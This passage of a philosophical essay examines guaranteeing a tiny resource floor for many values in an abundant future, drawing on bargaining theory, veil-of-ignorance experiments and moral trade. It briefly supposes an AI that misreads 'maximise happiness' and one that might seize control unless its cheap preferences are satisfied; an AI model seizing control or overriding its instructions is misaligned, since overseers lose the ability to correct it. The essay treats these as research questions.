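Values raise a similar problem, because there is no agreed way to count them. If each value received a fixed billionth of all resources, a church that split into a thousand sects would receive a thousand times as much. It would be better to give each value what it needs. A person who divided her wish to save a forest into separate wishes to save its northern and southern halves would then gain nothing, since the two halves need no more resources than the whole. A thousand sects might still ask for a thousand cathedrals, but building them would take a tiny share of the resources of a civilisation with billions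 of stars.

A few tastes would still take a lot of resources. An artist might want to arrange the stars of a galaxy into a sculpture. One such artist would use a 20-billionth of all resources, but 8 billion of them would use 40%, the same as giving each person a galaxy. A floor therefore needs a limit on the total resources it uses as well as a list of values. Bostrom and colleagues seem to have such a limit in mind when they write of realising a wide range of values with a minute fraction of total resources.

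Guaranteeing a minimum for several values may take fewer resources than the sum of what each needs alone, because the same resources can serve more than one value. Forethought calls such values resource-compatible and gives the example of people who care only about bliss and people who care primarily about wisdom. They could create a society whose members are both blissful and wise instead of dividing their resources. On a smaller scale, a single grant could protect a valley that contains a forest, the last speakers of a language and an old cathedral.

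### Keeping the values apart

People who want different things from different places might live far apart. *Earth-Cosmos Binary* (Baum and Owe, 2022) begins with a genie that can rearrange the accessible universe in any way that physics allows, but cannot decide what would be good. Someone who wished for the greatest possible welfare might find that the genie replaced human beings with something better at producing it. Baum and Owe are drawn to the intuition that it is good to make things better, but also to the intuition that it would be terrible to lose humanity and the rest of life on Earth.

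Their proposal, the Earth-cosmos binary, is to preserve Earth and some of its surroundings for the life that already exists here and use everything else to produce as much moral value as possible. They leave open where the boundary should lie, what to do on Earth and which kind of value to pursue elsewhere. A reserve the size of the Solar System would take about one star in 10^22, and one the size of the Milky Way would take one galaxy in 20 billion. Either would leave almost everything for producing moral value.

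People who want the most value possible would still do better without the reserve. Baum and Owe admit this and say they cannot definitively reject the argument for optimising Earth as well. They are more dismissive of the opposite demand, that humanity leave the whole cosmos as it is. They find it almost unthinkable that turning Earth into a dead planet could be an improvement, and infer that bringing dead planets to life would be good. An environmentalist who valued every untouched galaxy equally would disagree, and a reserve around Earth would protect almost none of what she values.

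The binary also offers some protection against mistakes. If an AI told to maximise happiness misinterpreted its instructions and filled the rest of the universe with smiling faces that feel nothing, there would still be life on Earth. Baum and Owe acknowledge that this depends on the AI keeping to the boundary, and an AI that misunderstood happiness might misunderstand the boundary too.

Their basic design protects only the area near Earth and pursues a single idea of value everywhere else. They suggest variants that loosen both restrictions. Other inhabited planets could have their own reserves, and the rest of the cosmos could be divided into regions of different sizes, each devoted to a different group's values.

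*Stratified Utopia* describes a future with many layers instead of one boundary. It distinguishes mundane values, such as raising children or enjoying a weekend with friends, from exotic ones, such as maximising total well-being. Mundane values need a modest amount of resources close to home. Exotic values are better satisfied the more resources they receive, wherever those resources are. The inner layers would therefore serve mundane values and the outer ones increasingly exotic values. The innermost layer would resemble the present world without extreme poverty or factory farming. Farther out, people would live for centuries, then in redesigned bodies, then in computer simulations. The outermost regions might contain nobody recognisably human, or nobody at all, only matter arranged to best serve some ideal. The layers resemble a floor in that mundane values are almost fully satisfied with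 a tiny share of resources.

The author thinks that something like this has a probability of about 5%. The estimate comes from multiplying rough probabilities for four premises:

- resources go to the values that care most about them (75%)
- mundane and exotic values have comparable influence when the division takes place (50%)
- they still want different resources at that time (45%)
- the division lasts (30%)

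The figures are guesses, and the author calls the multiplication naive, but it is telling that permanence gets the lowest one.

The essay also proposes "firewalls" that stop information from passing from the outer layers to the inner ones, so that life near Earth keeps its familiar character and people do not feel that their concerns are trivial. People in the inner layers might then live shorter and poorer lives without knowing they had an alternative. The author regards this as unjust and suggests moving them to an outer layer when they die, if on reflection they would want that. Firewalls also do not satisfy people who care about what happens elsewhere. If a woman on Earth wants there to be no agony in a distant galaxy, keeping her from hearing about it does not give her what she wants.

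This is an instance of the general objection to dividing values by region. A commenter on the essay imagined one person who sees wild nature as full of suffering and another for whom life managed by AI would be torture, and argued that no division could satisfy both. The author replied that people with the first view usually care about the total amount of suffering, so they would care far more about distant galaxies than about Earth. That is probably true of many of them, and it makes a compromise easier. But the author had no good answer for someone who insists that there be no suffering on Earth, except that such a view seems rare.

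The author's example of a harder case is the Temple Mount in Jerusalem. Some people would mourn if nobody ever rebuilt the Jewish temple there, and others would mourn if anyone destroyed the Al-Aqsa Mosque to make room for it. Each group wants only one hill, a tiny share of the universe, but more galaxies would not provide a second Temple Mount. So when Bostrom and colleagues speak of values that compete only for resources, they must mean resources that growth can multiply.

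Distance helps most when people disagree about how to live and can live in different places. It does not help when two groups need the same place, or when people object to a cruel practice wherever it happens.

### What a guarantee adds

Even if everyone agreed on which values to include and what to spend, the floor would still need to be secure. A high average level of generosity is no substitute. Compare a certain 0.1% of all resources with a 1% chance of receiving half of them. The gamble has an expected share of 0.5%, five times as large. The next table applies the three curves from the previous section and shows how fully each value is realised on average:

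| Kind of value | A certain 0.1% | A 1% chance of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Levels off, r/(r + k) | almost 100% | about 1% |
| Logarithmic | 75% | about 1% |
| Linear | 0.1% | 0.5% |

The gamble is better only for the linear value. For the value that levels off, the guarantee is about a hundred times better. The guarantee is also much better for the logarithmic value, although a small share would not come close to satisfying it. The guarantee therefore also helps some values that don't meet the strict definition of satiability.

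Some values can also be neglected even when total giving is generous. A civilisation might give away 10% of its resources, all of it to music and cathedrals, while the speakers of a minority language still had no school. A guarantee therefore has to cover each value on the list.

### Many actors or one generous ruler

In a note, Bostrom and colleagues mention two ways to bring about an epsilon-magnanimous future. Many actors with different values could each keep some influence over it, or one extremely powerful actor could be magnanimous.

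The advantage of having many actors is that they are unlikely to all neglect the same value. Suppose there are ten actors, each with a 30% chance of giving nothing to a certain value, and one donor is enough to fund it. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all ten give nothing is 0.3^10, or about 6 in a million, compared with 30% for a single ruler with the same character.

Independence is a strong assumption, though. All ten might take advice from the same AI system, adopt the same ideology or face the same economic pressure. Bostrom and colleagues warn, for example, that states that protect digital workers might lose business to states that don't, until none offers any protection. If there is a 5% chance that a shared cause makes all ten give nothing, the risk is at least 5%, more than 8,000 times the figure for independent actors. Adding another ten actors would barely reduce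 it. A single ruler with only a 3% chance of giving nothing would then be safer than the ten, though perhaps no one could be that confident about a ruler.

The actors might also each wait for others to contribute. *Endogenous Social Minimum*, an economics working paper, models a society in which voluntary contributions support a minimum standard of living. As the society grows while the distribution of wealth stays the same, total contributions fall towards zero. The temptation to rely on others may be weak when the floor needs very few resources, but binding commitments would remove that temptation.

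Having more actors makes it harder, however, to secure a value that needs everyone to cooperate. Suppose each of the ten rules a separate region, and each has the same 30% chance of permitting cruelty there. The chance that none of them permits it is 0.7^10, or about 3%. A basic income would have the same problem if each ruler looked after only the people in her own region. Many independent actors therefore help preserve a forest, which needs only one protector, but preventing cruelty everywhere calls for a common rule and somebody able to enforce it.

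Each route also affects which values receive attention. Forethought notes that when fewer people hold power, the correct moral views are less likely to be represented among them. A generous ruler would fund the values she knew and respected, and might never hear of the minority language. Many actors would know of more values, but they could also threaten one another. Forethought's example is someone who threatens to mistreat animals unless a person who cares about them hands over resources. A shared law against cruelty, combined with many independent sources of funds, would avoid the worst problems of both arrangements, provided that whoever enforced the law could not also seize the funds.

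### Making the guarantee last

To have a 90% chance of lasting a million years, a floor could have only about a one in 95,000 chance of failing in any one century. No human institution has a record long enough for anyone to infer such reliability. Forethought suggests that superintelligence might make unbreakable contracts possible. *Stratified Utopia* adds that defending a region might be much easier than conquering it, but also acknowledges that agreements made now might not bind anyone in the far future.

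Early decisions may be hard to reverse. Forethought argues that during the first periods of space settlement, humanity will capture essentially all the resources it will ever have, and that settlement could begin within years or decades if AI drives an industrial explosion. One reason to agree on a floor beforehand is that once settlers had claimed every galaxy, anyone who wanted to create one would have to persuade them to give something up.

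But an early agreement would reflect the opinions of the people who made it. Forethought counts it as a possible catastrophe if the first powerful generation fixes its unreflective values for all time. Bostrom and colleagues recall that the earliest laws against cruelty to animals struck many people as silly. A permanent list written then might well have left animals out, and one written today might leave out digital minds for the same reason.

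One remedy is to fix the budget but leave the list of values open. A civilisation could reserve a millionth of the affectable universe, or 20,000 galaxies, for values that nobody had yet recognised, leaving 99.9999% for other uses. This would not satisfy everyone. *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* criticises a settlement in which even the poorest person owns a galaxy, on the grounds that the number of years a person can live rises almost in proportion to her resources. The poorest would therefore die roughly a thousand times sooner than others because of how wealth happened to be distributed when advanced AI arrived. No minimum could satisfy a value that rises almost linearly with resources, as lifespan does here. But the objection is to making the whole distribution of wealth permanent, and a permanent floor would still allow everything above it to change.

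An open list still needs someone to decide what goes on it. Later generations might be able to add values but not remove them, but then mistakes would be protected too. If the founders had allowed the fights because they believed that the creatures felt no pain, their descendants would have to keep providing the planet even after learning otherwise. If the descendants could remove the fights from the list, they could also remove the minority language.

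## Stakeholders' preferences as a ground

The first reason for a floor is that many people would prefer a future with one to an otherwise similar future without one. This preference supports acting only if we also assume that anyone who can choose between two futures has a reason to choose the one that many people prefer. Bostrom and colleagues leave that premise unstated.

That premise has a moral reading and a prudential one. On the moral reading, people's preferences deserve respect even if they cannot insist on them. On the prudential reading, it is wise to please people who could otherwise cause trouble. Bostrom and colleagues allow for both, since they say they are interested in the self-interest of important constituencies and in political feasibility as well as in ethics. But only the moral reading gives a claim to someone like the speaker of a minority language who wants a school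 and has no influence.

### Who would prefer a floor

Some evidence suggests that people like guaranteed minimums. In *Distributional preferences in larger groups*, Fisman, Kuziemko and Vannutelli (2020) recruited participants through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and asked them to choose between pairs of income distributions. Each distribution covered at least seven people, with hypothetical incomes resembling those in the United States. Participants tended to choose the distribution in which the poorest person had more, but showed little concern for low incomes above the very bottom. A guaranteed minimum would roughly satisfy these preferences, although participants gave up no money of their own by choosing generously.

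Bostrom and colleagues point to human rights treaties as a sign of wide agreement that individuals should have substantial rights and power. Nearly every state has ratified the two main covenants, though China has not ratified the one on civil and political rights and the United States has not ratified the one on economic and social rights. The governments that signed these treaties don't always speak for their citizens.

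Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* offers a better reason to expect agreement, though the essay is mostly pessimistic about moral agreement. It describes two people who disagree about what is ultimately valuable, each of whom lists improvements to the world in order of priority. Both lists might begin with curing easily curable diseases and ending extreme poverty, because health and wealth are useful for almost any purpose. The lists diverge further down, where one person wants lives of pure bliss and the other wants lives in which people get what they prefer. A floor mostly consists of items from the top of such lists, so people who agree about little else could support it.

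However, a floor would not be a Pareto improvement, which is a change that makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. If a person with a linear value would otherwise control everything, the floor would take ε of what she wants.

Few people care only about a linear value, though. Suppose a woman gives 99% of the weight to the number of happy lives in the universe and 1% to a comfortable life for herself and her family. On this scale, a floor that used a trillionth of all resources would reduce total value by slightly less than a trillionth, while the comfortable life is worth a hundredth. She would therefore prefer the floor if it raised her family's chance of comfort by more than about one in ten billion.

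But if she were already very rich, she could buy the comfort herself and would not need a guarantee. Forethought expects linear preferences to become more common as people grow richer, because people who have satisfied their other wishes will spend additional wealth on whatever they never tire of. Long reflection with the help of superintelligent advisers might also make them more common. Powerful people could then be less inclined to support a floor in a very rich future than they are today, when few of them can be sure of ending up rich.

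### Adding up preferences

Since people disagree, whether their preferences support a guaranteed minimum depends on the method used to combine them. If the choice must be unanimous, a single person whose values are linear in resources can block the minimum.

Majority voting causes a different problem. Suppose 1,000 communities of equal size each want something different, such as a school or a forest, that would take a billionth of all resources. If people vote on the wishes one at a time, each loses 999 to one, because every other community would give up resources for something it does not want. If they vote on all the wishes together, each community gives up only a millionth of its share of resources and gets what it wanted, so the package could pass unanimously. A floor therefore has a better chance of passing as a package than as a series of separate proposals.

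Any 501 of the communities could still form a majority and pass a package that covered only themselves, which would use slightly fewer resources and leave the others with nothing. They would save less than half a millionth of all resources, so even mild dislike of the others would be a stronger motive than the saving.

We could instead add up people's satisfaction, scored from 0 for getting none of what they want to 1 for getting all of it. A floor for one person with a satiable value raises her score from 0 to 1 and lowers the score of each person with a linear value by ε. The total rises as long as fewer than 1/ε people have linear values. If ε is a trillionth, the floor raises the total even if almost a trillion people with linear values object to it.

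The size of this result depends on measuring everyone's preferences on the same scale. Someone who wants to fill the universe with happy people might reply that her preference matters far more than a wish for a village school, since the resources could support an enormous number of lives. If we measured everything by the number of happy lives, her loss would be larger. Using the same scale for everyone treats stakeholders as equals, which is a moral assumption she doesn't have to share.

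### People who have no vote

Bostrom and colleagues refer to "current stakeholders". The 10^35 human lives mentioned earlier outnumber the 8 billion people now alive by more than 10^25 to one, and Bostrom and colleagues add that the same stars could support 10^58 or more digital minds. Almost everyone a floor could affect does not exist yet.

Counting the preferences of future people is difficult because present choices help determine who will exist and what they will want. A government that planned a future without a guaranteed minimum could fill it with people who didn't want one. This would be easy with digital minds. Forethought warns that designers could create minds that never complain about servitude and even enjoy it, though their servitude might still be bad. If the preferences of such minds counted, their designers could produce as much approval as they wanted.

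Even a democracy that gave votes only to existing minds would face a version of this problem. Bostrom and colleagues see three options: it could deny equal votes to some digital minds equivalent to humans, restrict the creation of new voters, or accept that political power will go to whoever can pay for the most copies.

We could try to protect future people by considering what would be good for them instead of what they would say. That may be the best approach, but it replaces their preferences with a theory about their interests, so the first ground loses the advantage of letting people judge for themselves. If we keep to actual preferences, future people and created minds are protected only as far as people now alive care about them.

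Living people's preferences can change too, and those with power can change them. Forethought gives the example of polygamy, which was a defining practice of the Mormon Church until the United States government put the church under intense pressure. In 1890 the church's president announced a revelation against plural marriage, and today most Mormons disapprove of it. The super-persuader mentioned earlier, an AI that could persuade almost anyone of almost anything, might cause a similar change in an afternoon. If it convinced everyone that a floor was unnecessary, people's preferences would no longer be a reason to guarantee one. Yet it seems wrong that the powerful could escape an obligation by persuading people not to want what they were owed.

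Bostrom and colleagues suggest treating consent as valid only if the person had access to a qualified AI adviser, or if an "AI guardian" assigned to protect her had approved the deal. A similar condition could apply to preferences, so that a person's wish to give up her guaranteed minimum would count only if she had reached it with independent advice. Somebody would have to certify the advisers, and anyone who wanted to manipulate people would first try to influence the certification.

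### Preferences about other people's lives

So far we have counted every preference, whatever it was about. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977) that we should count personal preferences, which are about what one will have or do oneself, but not external preferences, which are about what other people will have or do. In his example, a city must choose between building a swimming pool and a theatre. Some residents who never swim want the pool because they admire athletes, and others because they think theatre is immoral. If the city counts these residents' wishes, swimmers benefit from other people's admiration as well as from their own desire to swim, and theatregoers lose because of what others think of them. Dworkin considered this a form of double counting that denies people equal treatment.

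In 1970 the economist Amartya Sen showed that preferences of this kind can also conflict with personal freedom. He imagined two men, one prudish and one lewd, and a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel then notorious for its sex scenes. The prude would like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the other man enjoy it. The lewd man would like to read it, but would prefer that the prude had to.

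If each man may decide for himself what he reads, nobody reading the book is better than the prude reading it, and the lewd man reading it is better than nobody reading it. But both men would prefer the prude to read it rather than the lewd man. A society that respects both personal freedom and unanimous preferences therefore ranks the options in a circle, so whatever it chooses, it ranks another option higher.

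A floor could lead to the same circularity. It is meant to let people use their share as they choose, which conflicts with satisfying everyone's wishes about how others use theirs. The conflict would not arise if planners counted only personal preferences. The man who wants no digital minds anywhere would lose his influence over other people's lives but keep his claim to a town where everyone has a biological body.

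But this would also exclude much of the support for a floor. The wish to end factory farming is an external preference, and so is the wish to save a forest one will never visit. Most of the ethical ideals and expressions of kindness on Bostrom and colleagues' list would not count. Some of the opposition would be excluded as well, because the wish for as many happy lives as possible in distant galaxies is about other people's lives. A planner who counted only personal preferences could ignore anyone who wanted to use a star for others' happiness instead of giving it to one person, which seems unfair to people with generous views.

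We can avoid most of these losses by considering why Dworkin's double counting was unjust. The city could afford only one building, so votes from the swimmers' admirers took something away from the theatregoers. If a pool and a theatre each cost a trillionth of the budget, the city could build both, and the admirers' votes would do no harm. Great wealth therefore weakens the case for ignoring benevolent preferences about others, but not the case for ignoring hostile ones. Closing the theatre to satisfy someone who wants it closed would still take it away from the people who enjoy it.

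### Agreement behind a veil of ignorance

A person's preferences about a guaranteed minimum depend on whether she expects to need it. We could make the choice fairer by asking what she would want if she did not know whether she would. People are in fact partly uncertain about this, which is why Bostrom and colleagues recommend sharing as a form of insurance. As most people gain wealth and power, additional amounts soon matter less to them, so they would benefit from agreeing early to share the winnings of whoever turned out to be lucky.

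People cannot easily buy this insurance for themselves. The companies that turn out to matter may be private, so outsiders may be unable to buy shares. A country may depend so heavily on one industry that it cannot spread its risks. Events may also move so quickly that most of the winning asset's growth is over by the time investors recognise it.

However, this argument gives a person with linear values no reason to support a guarantee, because they would be as happy with a 10% chance of everything as with a certain 10%. It also works only until the winner is known, since the winner no longer wants insurance. People would have to agree to the guarantee before then, and the agreement would have to bind a winner who would have reason to break it.

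Two thought experiments remove the time limit by imagining people who don't know what their own position will be. *Choosing Justice* (Frohlich and Oppenheimer 1992) traces this approach to the economist John Harsanyi, who asked in the 1950s what incomes rational, self-interested people would choose for their society if none of them knew which share they would get. He concluded that they would choose whatever gave the group the greatest utility. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls asked a similar question about people behind a "veil of ignorance" and concluded that they would make the worst-off person as well off as possible, a rule he called the difference principle.

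Frohlich and Oppenheimer thought that no philosopher could settle this alone in an armchair, so they put the question to groups of five students. The students first read about four principles: choose the distribution with the highest average income, choose the one with the highest minimum, choose the highest average among those with at least a certain minimum, or choose the highest average among those where the gap between richest and poorest stays within a limit. They practised on problems such as this one, where each distribution had five income classes (the averages assume that the classes are equally large):

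| Distribution | Lowest income | Highest income | Gap | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $12,000 | $32,000 | $20,000 | $21,600 |
| 2 | $13,000 | $28,000 | $15,000 | $20,000 |
| 3 | $14,000 | $31,000 | $17,000 | $21,200 |
| 4 | $15,000 | $21,000 | $6,000 | $18,200 |

Someone who wants the highest average would choose distribution 1, and someone who wants the highest minimum would choose distribution 4. Someone who wants the highest average with a minimum of $13,000 would choose distribution 3, and someone who wants the highest average with a gap of at most $15,000 would choose distribution 2.

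After passing a test on the principles, each student made four such choices alone. She then drew a slip from a bag, which assigned her to an income class, and earned a dollar for every $10,000 of income. Next, the group had to agree on a principle for a final round with higher stakes. The students did not know which distributions were available or which class they would be in. They talked for about 25 minutes on average and voted by secret ballot. If they could not agree unanimously, the experimenters picked a distribution at random.

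Of the 83 groups that needed unanimity, all but seven reached it. Those seven were all in Warsaw, where the experimenters had inadvertently ended discussion after five minutes. Of the 81 groups that chose a principle, about three in four chose the highest average with a guaranteed minimum. Ten chose the highest average alone, as Harsanyi predicted, and one chose the highest minimum, as Rawls predicted.

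The guaranteed minimum was the most popular choice at all four universities, in Manitoba, Maryland, Florida and Warsaw. Frohlich and Oppenheimer point out that the political settings differed widely, since Manitoba had a socialist government, Poland a communist regime and the United States a conservative president. To check their design, they also ran versions of the experiment with a wider spread of incomes, others in which students stood to lose part of a $40 credit, and one that never mentioned justice.

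The groups disagreed on how high the minimum should be. In North America it averaged between about $10,300 and $11,300, slightly above a hypothetical poverty line of $10,000, while the Polish groups averaged $19,700. In the discussions, students said they did not want anyone to starve but also wanted to preserve the incentive to work and the chance to become rich. The philosopher Richard Hare had made a similar point against Rawls. He argued that people insure their houses because losing a home with no money for another would be a calamity, but that wanting to rule out calamity is no reason to maximise the minimum however much everyone else loses.

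The students' favourite principle has the same structure as epsilon-magnanimity, with a guaranteed minimum and freedom above it. But the minimums they chose were a large part of an ordinary income. In the practice problem, a guarantee of $14,000 is two-thirds of the average, whereas the minimum in an extremely abundant future might be a trillionth of the average. We therefore can't infer from the experiments whether people would be content with so small a share, even if it bought them everything they needed. However, the students' main reason for keeping the minimum low was that people might stop working, which would matter much less in an economy run by machines.

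The experiments also left out the hardest cases. No participant wanted money for a linear value, and none represented animals or people not yet born. If the veil covered everyone who might exist, a self-interested person behind it might prefer using a star for 10^15 lives to giving it to one owner, since that would greatly improve her chance of living. Population ethicists disagree about whether she should count never existing as a loss, and reasoning from behind the veil cannot settle the question.

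Dworkin objected to Rawls that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all, which raises the question of why an imagined agreement should matter to anyone. If a veil of ignorance has moral force, that must be because it is fair to set aside one's own position when choosing rules for everyone. People who have already won must accept that idea of fairness before the veil gives them any reason to share.

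### A bargain over resources

Without a veil, people bargain from the positions they actually have. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for predicting or recommending the result. Under this rule, the sides choose the agreement that maximizes the product of their gains over the disagreement point, which is what each side gets if the talks fail. Because the gains are multiplied, we don't need to compare how much the two sides care. Measuring one side's satisfaction on a scale a million times larger would multiply every product by a million, so the same agreement would still have the largest product.

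Suppose one side has a linear value and the other has a satiable value that a share ε of resources would fully realise. If the satiable side gets a share x, the linear side's satisfaction is 1 − x and the satiable side's is min(x/ε, 1), which rises until x reaches ε and then stays at 1.

If disagreement would leave both sides with nothing, perhaps because they would destroy everything in a war, each side's gain from agreement equals its satisfaction. For x up to ε, the product of these gains is (1 − x)x/ε, which increases with x provided that ε is less than a half. Beyond ε, the product falls, because the linear side keeps losing while the satiable side gains nothing more. The agreement is therefore x = ε, which gives the satiable side its full floor.

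If the linear side can take everything without an agreement, its satisfaction at the disagreement point is already 1. Any positive x would make it worse off, so x = 0 and there is no floor.

Between these extremes, suppose that disagreement leads to a fight in which the winner takes everything, and the satiable side would win with probability w. Without an agreement, the linear side can expect a satisfaction of 1 − w and the satiable side w. The product of their gains from an agreement is

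(w − x)(x/ε − w)

This is largest when x = w(1 + ε)/2. If that exceeds ε, the agreement stops at x = ε, because a larger share is of no use to the satiable side. The satiable side therefore gets its full floor once w is greater than 2ε/(1 + ε), or about twice ε. For a floor that needs a billionth of all resources, the results are:

| Satiable side's chance of winning | Share it receives | How much of its floor it gets |
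|---|---|---|
| None | nothing | none |
| One in ten billion | a twentieth of a billionth | 5% |
| One in a billion | half a billionth | 50% |
| Two in a billion or more | a billionth | all of it |

The satiable side needs hardly any power to get a deal, because each side wants what the other can spare and both do better by agreeing than by fighting. If the satiable side has a 1% chance of winning, it can trade that chance of controlling everything for the certainty of getting all it wants. The deal raises the linear side's expected share from 99% to all but a billionth.

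The satiable side does not need a chance of winning. If it would certainly lose but the fight would destroy a fraction c of all resources, the product of the gains is (c − x)x/ε. The two sides then agree on x = c/2, capped at ε, so being able to destroy two billionths of all resources is also enough to secure the full floor. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* argues similarly that developers should consider granting AI systems' wishes when they take little to satisfy, such as a wish for high scores, partly because a system that already has what it wants has less to gain from seizing control.

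None of this helps anyone who can neither win nor do damage. Animals, infants and future people are in the top row of the table, with a chance of zero. The calculation also assumes that both sides know w and keep their promises, and that a fight would be decisive.

The timing of the bargain also matters. Forethought notes that if people bargained now, many would get most of what they want from goods they soon have enough of. If they bargained when they were already very rich, they would have those goods, and they could value each further unit of resources as much as the last. A share that would have satisfied them earlier would then seem tiny.

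### Moral trade and the Milky Way

People can bargain for moral ends as well as selfish ones. *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) describes two friends, Victoria and Paul. Victoria is a vegetarian who worries about animal suffering. Paul donates a tenth of his income to poor countries and thinks that animals do not matter morally, though he enjoys many vegetarian dishes. They agree that he will stop eating meat as long as she gives 1% of her income to fight global poverty. The trade makes the world better by both their standards, because his small sacrifice sends several hundred dollars a year to the poor and she roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering.

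Ord defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. Even opponents can trade this way if they agree on something. For example, if two colleagues plan to give $1,000 each to opposite sides of a gun control campaign, their gifts would largely cancel out, so they could send the $2,000 to Oxfam instead. In the American presidential elections of 2000 and 2004, thousands of people used websites to arrange vote swaps between safe states and swing states.

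Ord also considers what to do when every available agreement would make somebody worse off. For example, two people could achieve more by working together on one project, but each would rather work alone on his own project than join the other's. They might toss a coin to choose the project, or the person whose project is chosen might compensate the other by donating to a charity the other likes. Either method might help with a dispute over a unique place, such as the Temple Mount. But both sides would have to accept that a chance of having the place, or a payment, could make up for losing it, and many believers would find such an offer insulting.

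Forethought applies moral trade to the whole future. Suppose most people would regard the common-sense utopia described earlier as close to the best possible future, while a smaller group are total utilitarians, who want the greatest possible sum of well-being. The first group could turn the Milky Way into that utopia, and the second could use all the other galaxies within reach. Each group would get a future that it considers nearly as good as possible.

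One galaxy in 20 billion is a share of 5 × 10^-11. By the calculation above, the common-sense group would secure that galaxy if its chance of winning a fight were above about one in ten billion. If everyone had an equal chance of controlling the future, a single person out of 8 billion would have a slightly higher chance than that. The utilitarians would give up one part in 20 billion of their value and avoid a fight.

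If the common-sense group held nearly all the power instead, it would have little use for the other galaxies, and the utilitarians might get them in exchange for a small favour. But the common-sense group may also have no strong reason to give them up, and could keep them out of caution or as a nature reserve. The compromise also works only if neither side is troubled by what happens in the other's territory. As we saw earlier, most people would want to be sure that the utilitarian galaxies contained no cruelty, and that would require a common rule as well as a boundary.

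Trade helps much less when both sides have linear values, because each galaxy one side gains is one the other loses. They can still both gain if the same resources serve both values, as in the society that is both blissful and wise. Otherwise, similarity between their views can even reduce the gains from trade. In Forethought's example, Annie and Bob both care about worship but worship different gods, while Claudia cares about the environment. Annie would probably gain more from trading with Claudia than with Bob, since nobody can worship both gods at once. This suggests that bargaining helps satiable values more than linear ones, because almost anyone can spare the resources to satisfy them.

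Moral trade also depends on trust, and Ord distinguishes two kinds. Victoria has to trust that Paul is not secretly eating meat, which she might check from time to time, and that he would not have become a vegetarian anyway, which nobody can check. The Milky Way compromise mainly needs the first kind. Distant settlers would have to stay out of a galaxy that they might one day be able to seize, though everyone would notice if they entered it.

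### Threats

People who can gain by agreeing to stop doing something have a reason to start. Ord acknowledges that people who think animals have no moral value might begin eating meat in the hope that others would pay them to stop. He doesn't think this could make moral trade harmful overall, since people would stop making offers if they believed the offers were making things worse.

A person who declines an ordinary offer is no worse off than if nobody had made it, but a threat is harder to escape. In Forethought's example, someone threatens to mistreat animals, and a person who cares about them loses whether he pays or refuses. By that person's standards, the world would have been better if the threatener had never existed.

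We can add this to the bargain over resources. Suppose that the satiable side has a chance of winning of about 2ε, just enough for a full floor. The linear side now threatens that if there is no agreement, it will also do something that the other side hates, at no cost to itself. Let t be how bad this would be, on a scale where getting the full floor is worth 1. The satiable side's disagreement point falls from w to w − t, and Nash's rule gives

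x = (w(1 + ε) − εt)/2

If the threatened harm is as bad as the floor is good (t = 1), the satiable side gets only half its floor. If the harm is twice as bad, the satiable side gets nothing, even though nobody carries out the threat. A greater chance of winning would protect the satiable side against this threat, but the linear side could threaten something worse.

People sometimes carry out threats, either to show that they are serious or because a victim refuses to give in. Forethought concludes that this could destroy most of the value of the future even if it used only a small fraction of all resources, because on many moral views terrible things weigh more than good ones, and they may also take fewer resources to produce. People with good values may be especially vulnerable, since they care about what happens to others and are less willing to make threats themselves. If such threats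 could be prevented, Forethought thinks compromise would probably lead to a mostly great future on every kind of view it considers except the linear ones.

A legal ban on threats seems the natural solution, but according to the essay, it probably wouldn't win everyone's agreement or last. Someone with a lot to gain from threats would demand something in return for giving them up, and that demand would itself be a threat. A ban would be easier to agree on before anyone knew who would be in a position to make threats. It would also have to distinguish threats from hard bargaining. In the calculation above, the satiable side also used a threat, getting a full floor through its ability to destroy two billionths of everything.

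### Moral force or bargaining power

Rawls distinguished an overlapping consensus, which people keep for moral reasons, from a modus vivendi, which they keep only while it suits them. A floor that came from Nash's bargain would be a modus vivendi. If the satiable side lost all chance of winning a fight, the linear side would have no reason to respect the floor, even though the satiable side wanted it as much as before.

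The veil of ignorance gives a nearly identical result, even if the people who want the floor have no power to fight for it. Someone behind Harsanyi's veil, with an equal chance of being anyone, would add up people's satisfaction as we did earlier. She would fund a floor whenever the proportion of people who wanted it exceeded ε/(1 + ε). For a floor that needed a billionth of all resources, nine people out of 8 billion would be enough. Rawls's rule, applied to satisfaction instead of income, leads to x = ε/(1 + ε), which gives the satiable side almost all of its floor.

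So the first ground has moral force only for people who already accept that others' wishes deserve some weight in their own right. Even a small weight can be enough, because satisfying a satiable wish takes so few resources. A planner who gave a stranger's wish for a school a millionth of the weight of her own aims should still grant it if it used a billionth of her resources. Someone who cares only about the total amount of happiness gives no weight to the wish itself. She would count the children's happiness at the school, but would build it only if no other use of the resources produced more happiness. Stakeholders' preferences can influence her only through what the stakeholders can offer or threaten.

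For the same reason, stakeholders may have more influence now than they will ever have again. Rulers today need workers, soldiers and taxpayers. Bostrom and colleagues point out that automated security and surveillance could allow a regime to survive without the support of the public or even of a wider elite. Its citizens would want a floor as much as before, but they might have almost no chance of winning one by force or by refusing to work. If they hope to rely on their bargaining power, they will need to use it before then to get an agreement that still binds the regime when that power is gone.

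## Moral uncertainty as a ground: weighing theories by expected value

Moral uncertainty, the second reason for a floor, applies even to a ruler who has nothing to gain or fear from anyone else, as long as she doubts her own moral views. Suppose she controls the affectable universe and thinks it would be best to fill it with as many happy lives as possible. She admits that what matters might instead be the welfare of people already alive or the survival of Earth's forests and languages. One galaxy out of 20 billion would be enough for all of them. Setting it aside loses almost nothing if her favourite theory is correct, and avoids a terrible mistake if it is wrong.

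The argument assumes that her doubts should affect what she does and that the loss of a galaxy is almost nothing. Philosophers have disputed the first assumption. The second depends on how we compare amounts of value across moral theories.

A ruler who feels no moral doubt probably should feel some. As MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord note in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), people who claim to be 98% certain of something are wrong about 30% of the time, and most experts are just as overconfident. Nobody can check moral opinions in the same way, but it would be surprising if people judged their own reliability better in ethics than in almost everything else.

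### Should moral doubts affect action?

In one of the book's examples, Jane must choose between foie gras and a vegetarian risotto that she would enjoy equally. She thinks animal welfare probably doesn't matter, but only the foie gras could be a moral mistake, so the risotto seems the sensible choice. A floor is harder to justify, because the ruler gives up something valuable according to her favourite theory.

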